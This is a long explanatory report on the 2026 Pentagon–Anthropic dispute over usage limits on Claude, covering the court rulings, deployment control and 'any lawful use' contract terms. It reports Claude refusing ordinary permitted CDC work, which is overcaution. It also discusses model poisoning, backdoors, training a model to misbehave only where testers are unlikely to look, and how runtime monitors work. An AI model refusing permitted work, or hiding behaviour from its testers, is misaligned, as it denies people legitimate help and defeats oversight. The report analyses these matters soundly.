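# Who Decides How a Government May Use an AI Model It Licenses

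## The dispute that raised the question

Governments license AI models from private companies under terms that can limit how the models are used. In 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed publicly over two such limits. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets with no person involved. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The department, also known as the Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and both sides used that name during the dispute.

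### A product without a fixed purpose

A general-purpose model is an AI system that people can use for many tasks its developer never specified. Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from a very large amount of text and can respond to requests in ordinary words with an analysis, a summary or working computer code. With access to other software, it can also carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an extreme possible use, in which Claude would identify an object as a military target,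 determine that the conditions for an attack hold, and launch the strike.

The manufacturer and the military settle most of what a missile can be used for at the design stage, so the contract doesn't need a clause against using it to monitor Americans. Such a clause makes sense for a general-purpose model, because the same copy that summarises foreign intelligence reports could also sort records of Americans' movements if a user asked it to. Limits on the model's use therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the contract, the model's training or the law. A military has a reason to resist those limits, since it cannot list in advance every use it will need.

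The developer, here Anthropic, is the company that trains the model and sets the licence terms. The operator, here the Pentagon or one of its contractors, runs the model for its own purposes. There are often other companies between them, so a Pentagon analyst who uses Claude may have no dealings with Anthropic. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors have built Claude into products that they sell to the government.

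The usage policy, the part of the licence that lists what a customer agrees not to do, binds the operator to the developer's wishes. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for the public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of the dispute so far. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two uses that became known as Anthropic's red lines. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

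### Three things "control" can mean

Much of the argument was about who controlled Claude, and the word covered several different powers.

One kind of control is control over uses, which means deciding what kinds of work the model may be used for. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans is an example, because it rules out a category of work in advance, regardless of the target or occasion.

A developer can control the model itself by training it to refuse some requests or by replacing it with a version that behaves differently. Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, the D.C. Circuit noted, and trains it on a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. Such a limit does not depend on the customer keeping a promise, but it can also block requests from customers whom nobody meant to stop. In 2025 the commercial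 version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Control over missions means approving or blocking a particular operation, such as a strike on a particular building. The Pentagon's most serious charge was that Anthropic had sought this kind of control. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum (the Michael memo) on March 2, 2026 to justify acting against the company. He asserted that Anthropic had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denied this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company's limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

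In practice these powers can overlap. If a commander cannot tell whether a banned category covers a particular operation, someone has to interpret the ban, and if the developer does so, a limit on uses has given it a say in a mission. Both sides could therefore give opposite accounts of the same clause in good faith.

### From first use to removal

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year the limits caused no visible trouble. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both red lines were in the usage policy throughout, so it is hard to argue that the Pentagon had always seen them as a danger. The District Court found that the Pentagon had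 identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term that let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two red lines. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording for three months, starting on December 4.

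On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. His memorandum dismissed "Utopian Idealism" in favour of "Hard-Nosed Realism". After the order, Michael could offer Anthropic less, because any exception for the company would have been an exception to a department-wide rule. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools in any lawful scenario, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February.

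Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

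Anthropic refused on February 26. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei wrote, but he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. The company had seen a late compromise draft and thought it worthless. PBS reported that Anthropic objected to "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This went well beyond ending a contract. According to one unnamed source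 in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted. The deal would have required the company to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. If the source is right, the final disagreement was over surveillance.

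Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply ChatGPT for classified work. It said it had sought similar protections, and it later amended the agreement. Altman conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Hegseth made the designations formal on March 3 under two statutes. Section 3252 is part of defence procurement law, and Section 4713 comes from a 2018 act on supply chain security. A court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives Section 4713 as the basis for a March 3 determination. Anthropic received a letter on March 4, and the Pentagon announced the next day that the designation was "effective immediately", as Fortune (2026) reported.

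Yet on the morning of March 4 Michael had sent Amodei another email about the contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." The District Court found this hard to reconcile with his description, two days earlier, of a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. The two could be consistent, because the Michael memo attributed the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's insistence on its terms, so a signed agreement might have lowered the risk again. But on that reading, the danger came largely from the company's refusal and much less from any flaw in the software.

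Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. A federal court in California set aside the Section 3252 designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still open on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court was likely to grant it.

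Removing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned. Its chief information officer had allowed 180 days from March 5, until September 1. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. In early October the BBC reported the Pentagon's statement that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". So the government could replace a developer whose terms it disliked, but it needed about seven months to do it.

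### What each side said it wanted

Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He argued that the president and the American people should determine what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Pentagon officials insisted that they did not want either forbidden use. Their spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. Michael argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both. Beyond that, he told CBS News, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

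Amodei accepted that the Pentagon and not private companies "makes military decisions". He objected to the two uses for different reasons. Fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, he wrote, but today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, an objection that better technology could remove. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a more capable model would make it worse. He argued that where such surveillance was legal, this was only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life.

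The two positions were close on paper. The Pentagon denied wanting the uses that Anthropic sought to forbid, and Anthropic denied seeking the power over operations that the Pentagon accused it of wanting. They still failed to agree, partly because they meant different things by surveillance. Parnell was talking about conduct that is already illegal, whereas Amodei was worried about the purchase and analysis of records that the law permits. Another obstacle was the question of who could change the rules. The Pentagon can revise its own policies, so they give a developer no lasting assurance. But a developer can also revise its usage policy, and voters have no say in that. Even if the Pentagon never expected to reach a limit, accepting it would have given a private company a part in deciding where the limit lay.

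The dispute is partly about which uses are lawful and what a government may legally do to a supplier that refuses. The government may clearly stop buying, and Amodei himself called the choice of contractor the Pentagon's prerogative. It is much less clear whether the government may also shut the company out of other firms' contracts or force it to supply the model. The dispute is also partly about the technology. The Michael memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic says it can do nothing to a model once the Pentagon has it. Even if the legal and technical questions were settled, people would still disagree about who ought to decide, because a government can have a legal right to a use that it would be wrong to pursue, and a company that is right about the danger may have no mandate to set the rule.

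## What a developer can still control after delivery

Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off during a military operation depends mostly on whose computers were running it. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it. A developer that keeps the only copy has a lot of day-to-day power over its customers, but loses most of it when it hands a copy over.

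### Where the model runs

In the usual commercial arrangement, the model's weights stay on the developer's own cloud, and the customer sends requests to it over the internet. The developer can therefore scan or block requests, replace the model with a newer one, or close the account, as technology suppliers have sometimes done to state customers.

On a classified network, the government or a cloud company runs a copy of the model that the developer supplies but cannot access once it is there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a customer can download them and run the model on its own machines, and the developer may never find out.

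| Means of control | Developer's cloud | Classified network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer, until delivery | Developer, until release; after that, the holder can train its copy further |
| Real-time safeguards | Developer | Government or its cloud company | Holder of the copy |
| Usage policy | Developer writes it and can enforce it by blocking requests | Developer writes it but relies on the customer to comply | Developer may attach licence terms but can rarely check compliance |
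| Hosting | Developer | Government or its cloud company | Holder of the copy |
| Monitoring | Developer | Government or its cloud company | Holder of the copy |
| Replacement by a new version | Developer decides when | Developer trains the new version; government decides whether to install it | Developer may publish a new version; holder decides whether to use it |

Hosting got little attention in the dispute, but whoever hosts a model comes closest to being able to shut it off. On a classified network, that is whoever runs the computers. If a cloud company runs them, the Pentagon depends on that company even though Anthropic cannot reach the model.

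### Limits that travel with the model

The effects of training are in the weights, so they remain after the model is delivered. The D.C. Circuit took its account of this from Anthropic's leaders. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, said that training on the company's constitution makes Claude follow "a set of normative principles", including respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei wrote that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A model trained this way may refuse a request that conflicts with its principles, even on a network where nobody at Anthropic knows about the request.

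A developer can also train a model not to refuse work the customer needs. The commercial version of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed in the D.C. Circuit in April. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle such material better and gave it different safety guardrails.

Anthropic wrote its published constitution for its general-access models, and the document does not govern Claude Gov. Anthropic trains the military models too, so they may have principles of their own, but the public cannot look them up. Someone who reads in the constitution that Claude should respect privacy cannot assume that Claude Gov would respond cautiously to a request to profile Americans. The Pentagon also cannot treat the constitution as a description of the product it licensed. Kaplan's and Amodei's remarks about Claude's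 values are good evidence of what Anthropic's training can do, but weaker evidence of what it did to the military models.

This gap partly supports one of the government's later arguments, which Lawfare described as a concern that "undisclosed guardrails" served the company's "private view of morality" and could endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic could address much of this concern by giving the Pentagon a written account of what it has trained Claude Gov to refuse. The account could be classified. The Pentagon would then know what to test for, but the Americans whose records the model might sort would still not see the account.

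### The refusals at the CDC

Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 are the best-documented case of a safeguard hindering a government customer's work. The agency was using the commercial version, and a likely reason for the refusals is that Anthropic has to set that version's safeguards for a public it cannot vet. A question about a dangerous pathogen is routine at a public health agency but could look alarming from an anonymous user.

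The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's repair was meant to suit the CDC's "mission and expertise". During the contract talks, Amodei told Michael by email that the issue was "now almost resolved". The court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the outcome.

The D.C. Circuit was less forgiving of refusals, and counted it in the Pentagon's favour that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". The CDC case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which has different guardrails. Anthropic gave evidence that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage restrictions. Still, the court had a point about the consequences of refusals. A health agency can usually wait while a supplier fixes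 a problem, but a military unit in the middle of an operation may not be able to. The repair would probably also take longer on a classified network, because the isolation that protects the Pentagon from interference also prevents Anthropic from helping quickly. If the refusal came from training, Anthropic would have to train another model, and the Pentagon would have to test and install it.

### What Anthropic can do to Claude Gov

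Most of the evidence on remote access comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government did not rebut his account of what Anthropic can access, and its lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing in their own arguments. The District Court treated the main facts as undisputed.

The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that check for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that after deployment it cannot operate or access any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as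 harmless and suspect, and a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of trouble.

Enforcement of the usage policy for Claude Gov depends on the customer's honesty. If an analyst broke the policy by using the model to compile profiles of Americans, Anthropic would find out only if someone told the company or the press. Anthropic could then protest, go to court or decline to supply the next version, but the existing copy would keep working.

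A deployed Claude model does not learn from the people who use it, and its weights stay the same until someone replaces them. The District Court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also cannot send out a small correction, as the maker of an ordinary program would, but has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

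The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before they approve it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with that of other models and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, although it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. So if Anthropic wanted to change Claude's behaviour during an operation, it would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon would have to test, approve and install it before the operation ended.

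### From the kill switch to the next version

Michael described a much more dangerous product in his March 2 memo, which called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He warned of a shutdown or a change in mid-operation, hidden biases, backdoors (concealed ways to enter or control a system), and drift, in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic.

The Pentagon's file contained almost no support for the claim that Anthropic could create a backdoor or disable a deployed model. The District Court could not find even a general description of technology that would make either possible. Drift can be a problem in a system that keeps learning after delivery, but Claude Gov does not keep learning. A static model's knowledge instead goes out of date because nobody adds new data.

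The government then changed its argument. In a declaration to the court on March 17, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Their new worry was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a version it had secretly trained to misbehave. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

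The D.C. Circuit accepted the narrower argument. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). His majority opinion in September took the same approach. Anthropic had assured the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", but the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can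 label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The court's answer describes the technology correctly. A customer that wants the newest model has to accept the choices of the people who trained it, and holding a static copy of the current model gives it no say in the next one. But every developer shapes its models through training, so the point applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. The District Court went further and observed that many defence IT suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. The remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic in particular. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Whether such distrust can justify excluding a supplier is a legal question. Technically, though, a red line in a contract differs from a poisoned model because the Pentagon can read a new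 contract term before it signs, while the danger of a poisoned model is that Anthropic would not have disclosed it.

The Pentagon's level of concern about the next version should therefore depend on how much its testers can find. In the excerpt of the opinion in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A refusal could have that effect without anyone deliberately shutting the model down. Testers should catch the common refusals, since these turn up in normal use. They will miss some rare ones because they can try only a small sample of the situations that a general-purpose model will meet. A developer trying to deceive them could train the model to misbehave only in circumstances they were unlikely to try. The government never explained in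 its file why its testing would fail to reveal hidden biases, and it had no evidence that Anthropic had ever planned such deceptive training. But a clean test result cannot rule out that kind of training in Claude or any other model.

### What a state can do about it

The simplest precaution is version locking. The state tests and approves one version and keeps using it, whatever the developer does later. This addresses the fear of a poisoned update, because the state installs no updates. The drawback is that the state falls behind. One speaker at the May hearing said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", Axios reported. The government's behaviour suggests that it would find it hard to stay on an old version. In April, a few weeks after the designations, the White House was discussing collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports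 said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

The Pentagon would also need a lasting licence for a locked copy, since it might have a working model on its computers but no right to keep using it after the contract ends. It could bargain for a longer licence or broader rights in the model, but a developer would probably set a high price because the weights are its most valuable property. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's recent efforts to acquire intellectual property rights in military AI as "a conflicted strategy pursued by threats and punitive measures", an approach that is unlikely to make developers more willing to grant those rights.

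Rollback rights are a compromise between locking the model to one version and trusting every update. The state installs each new version but keeps the previous one ready, so it gets the improvements and can go back if someone notices a fault in time. It has to pay for the computing capacity to keep two versions available and keep the software around the model compatible with the older one, which gets harder as people come to rely on the newer one's abilities. For a critical system, the state could run both versions on the same tasks for a while and look into any case where the new model refuses and the old one does not.

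Neither measure helps much if the developer and the state permanently stop working together. In that case the state needs a second supplier, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how hard it is to switch. Civilian offices that used Claude as a general assistant could drop it quickly. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week of the president's announcement. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon, which had Claude inside classified systems, took about seven months.

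Some contractors had built Claude into their products or used it to make them. Trade associations told the District Court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" and had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. A government can't replace a model quickly if it doesn't know where the model is used. On March 2, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An earlier inventory would have saved some of that work.

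If each program sends its requests directly to Claude, engineers have to change every program to remove Claude. They can avoid much of this work by sending all requests through a common layer that the government owns, which passes them to whichever model is in use. The government would also keep its own prompts, records and tests outside the supplier's platform, so that it could try a rival model on the same work and see where the results were worse. A second model could handle a small share of the real work all the time, to give staff some practice with it before an emergency.

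All of this costs money even if the main supplier never causes trouble. The government has to vet and test every model it keeps in reserve, and the vetting for Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months. A common layer also can't remove all the differences between models. A prompt that works well with one may work badly with another, and a program that uses only their shared features loses some of the best model's capabilities. Several suppliers may also have the same objections. Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines, so if the Pentagon moved from Anthropic to OpenAI to get fewer limits, it was relying more on the new contract than on any difference in outlook.

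An open-weight model removes the risk that a supplier will withdraw it, because the state can keep its own copy indefinitely. The state can also train that copy further. But it has to take on a commercial supplier's usual work, including finding the computers, securing the system and fixing faults, and it may have to settle for a less capable model. The original developer's training also remains in the weights. A state that fears hidden behaviour in an American company's model has at least as much reason to examine an open-weight model from abroad, because it may have no contract with the developer and nobody to question.

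A state could instead train its own model from scratch and hold every means of control itself. It would need computing power, data and researchers whom private companies also want to hire, and to keep up it would need them again for each new generation of models. This might make sense for a narrow military task that a small specialised model can handle. For a general-purpose model it is by far the most expensive choice, and officials would still have to test the result, since a state's own engineers can also build a model that refuses requests it should carry out.

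## What an "any lawful use" clause gives the government

A government that licenses a model has to agree with the developer on its permitted uses, and in January 2026 the Pentagon set out its position in advance. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, as a memorandum from Hegseth, is mostly about adopting AI faster. It sets up seven flagship projects and orders officials to remove obstacles. Near the end, under a heading about "Responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

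The word "may" makes this a strict test, because a limit fails if it could ever interfere with something lawful, even if it never has. Anthropic's two red lines therefore failed the day Hegseth signed, although the Pentagon said it wanted neither of the uses they prohibited.

In the same passage, Hegseth also rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that gets in the way of truthful answers. The Pentagon issued contract templates for that rule on October 20, and each military department or command can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). But Hegseth wanted the lawful-use language to be the same everywhere.

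Hegseth did not supply the wording of the "any lawful use" clause. A law firm noted on LexBlog that the Pentagon had not yet released it, and interpreted the policy to mean no usage limits "beyond those imposed by statute". In a speech on January 12, Hegseth said that responsible AI meant AI used "within the laws governing the activities of the department".

### How the clause works

Under an ordinary usage policy, a customer can break the licence without breaking the law. Suppose an analyst has a model turn location records the Pentagon lawfully bought into profiles of thousands of Americans. Anthropic's policy would forbid this. An any-lawful-use clause with no other restrictions would allow it, as long as the analysis was also legal. Under such a clause, the developer can't forbid lawful uses it objects to.

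An "any lawful use" clause does not change how the model itself behaves. A model that refuses certain requests will still refuse them even if the contract permits the use, and a developer that runs its own filters can keep running them unless it agrees to further terms. A customer that wants full use of a model therefore has a reason to negotiate over refusals and safety settings too.

The Pentagon has a practical argument for a single standard. It now buys from many suppliers and wants to swap one model for another. If each model came with its own list of banned uses, a planner would have to know which model a piece of software ran on before using it for a task, and a use allowed with one model might be banned with its replacement. With the same clause in every contract, staff need to learn only one set of rules, which they have to follow anyway.

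An "any lawful use" clause names no one to decide what is lawful, so in practice the operator decides first, because its staff choose what to ask the model and its lawyers advise them. On a classified network, hardly anyone else will know the question came up. A court could rule on it later, but only if someone who knew about the use brought a case the court was willing to hear. The clause gives the developer's opinion of the law no special weight. Most military suppliers are in the same position, and few people would want a truck manufacturer to review the legality of a convoy. The arrangement is still a problem because the Pentagon judges the legality of uses it wants, often in secret and in an area where the law is unsettled.

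Unless the contract gives a date, "lawful" will probably mean lawful at the time of use. The permitted uses could then grow without any change to the contract if Congress loosened a statute or the president replaced an executive order, or shrink if Congress passed a ban. A developer that wants to avoid this has to tie the contract to the rules in force on a particular date.

A developer that thinks a use is unlawful can protest, end the contract if its terms allow, or sue, but only if it learns of the use. If it thinks a lawful use is wrong, the clause gives it no breach to complain of. It could still decline to supply the next model. That would matter to the Department of War, because Hegseth's memorandum calls for vendors' latest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". By that standard, a refusal would start to harm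 the department within about a month. A company considering refusal would also have to weigh what the government did to Anthropic.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI has published more of its terms than any other company that accepted the lawful-use standard. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28, the day after the deal, quotes what the company calls the relevant language. That language allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then sets several limits.

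The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A similar condition covers other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval. Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with a list of surveillance laws and directives. The contract rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also bars use of the system for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it.

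Each of these limits depends on a rule outside the contract. OpenAI summarizes them in much more absolute terms, as three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans repeated the red lines in September and said that the signed agreement reflected them. But under the published wording, if no law or policy requires human control of a certain weapon, the contract does not require it either.

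On March 2, after three days of criticism, OpenAI announced added language that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought on the market. This goes further than the original terms. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic, which, according to Axios' unnamed source, would have required the company to allow the collection or analysis of such data. The Pentagon may have softened its position within three days, or the source may have been wrong. The Pentagon may also have given up little, because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still allow much of what it wants to do. For example, an analyst who searches a bulk data set for a foreign suspect will process many Americans'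 records without meaning to monitor any of them.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise is not in the contract language the company quoted. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether it was binding, since OpenAI had not released the contract. When a member of the public pressed OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan on this, she replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

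### The safeguards OpenAI kept

OpenAI trusts its technical arrangements more than the contract's wording. It describes a "cloud-only deployment" in which it runs and updates the "safety stack", its name for the layers of safeguards around a model. It says these safeguards will let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms.

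If this description is accurate, OpenAI has far more day-to-day power over the Pentagon's model than Anthropic ever had. Anthropic cannot see prompts to Claude Gov, and its monitor there cannot block anything. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers on a live system, which is close to the access Michael warned about in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon accepted this, which suggests that the objection to Anthropic was more about written limits, or the company itself, than about technical access.

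OpenAI also argues that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on an "edge" device, meaning a computer on or near the weapon. This is partly right, since a drone that depends on a distant data centre is useless once an enemy jams its connection, and delay matters in combat. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a working link, or rank them for a person who approves each one in seconds.

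How well the safeguards work in practice is hard to judge from outside. In early March, Fortune (2026) described the technical systems as ones that OpenAI "plans to build". Biddle later obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers, many heavily redacted, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the Pentagon blacked out completely. The papers Biddle received on Google and xAI have no such section, but he was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may have one.

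Another released document shows that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the phrase in a contract modification labelled P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a modification with that label. OpenAI says the document Biddle found was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. It is unclear which account is right, but nobody disputes that the Pentagon made the request. Training a model to refuse as little as possible would be another way to give the customer the freedom it gets from the lawful-use clause.

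### Google, xAI and the later signatories

Google's classified deal followed in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through its own source that the agreement allows "all lawful use". The other details come from a Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post, that cites the technology news site The Information. Reuters could not verify them.

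According to that account, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" them, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers who want to create a duty usually write "shall" or "must", so "should" looks more like a shared hope. The phrase about oversight may apply to both uses, in which case domestic mass surveillance with appropriate oversight would be acceptable. The agreement denies Google any right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", but does not address who decides whether a decision was lawful.

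Google also reportedly gave up control of its safeguards. It must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal, writing that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. Responding to critics, a Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company applied its expertise to areas such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). The reported clause is not limited to such work, and Reuters noted that the military also uses classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting.

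Much less is public about the deal for classified use that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, reached in February. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The release describes the permitted scope as "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms. That phrase could have quite different effects in each contract because the companies do different things. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle for cloud computing, while Reflection had not yet released a model.

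| Company | Permitted use | Known limits | Who controls the safeguards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Weapons and high-stakes decisions: where existing rules require a human. Surveillance: no deliberate monitoring of Americans, even with bought data | OpenAI, by its own account | Excerpts published by OpenAI |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Statement that the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | Google, but it must help adjust them on request | Press reports; Axios confirmed only the lawful-use term |
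| SpaceX (xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public | Pentagon press release |

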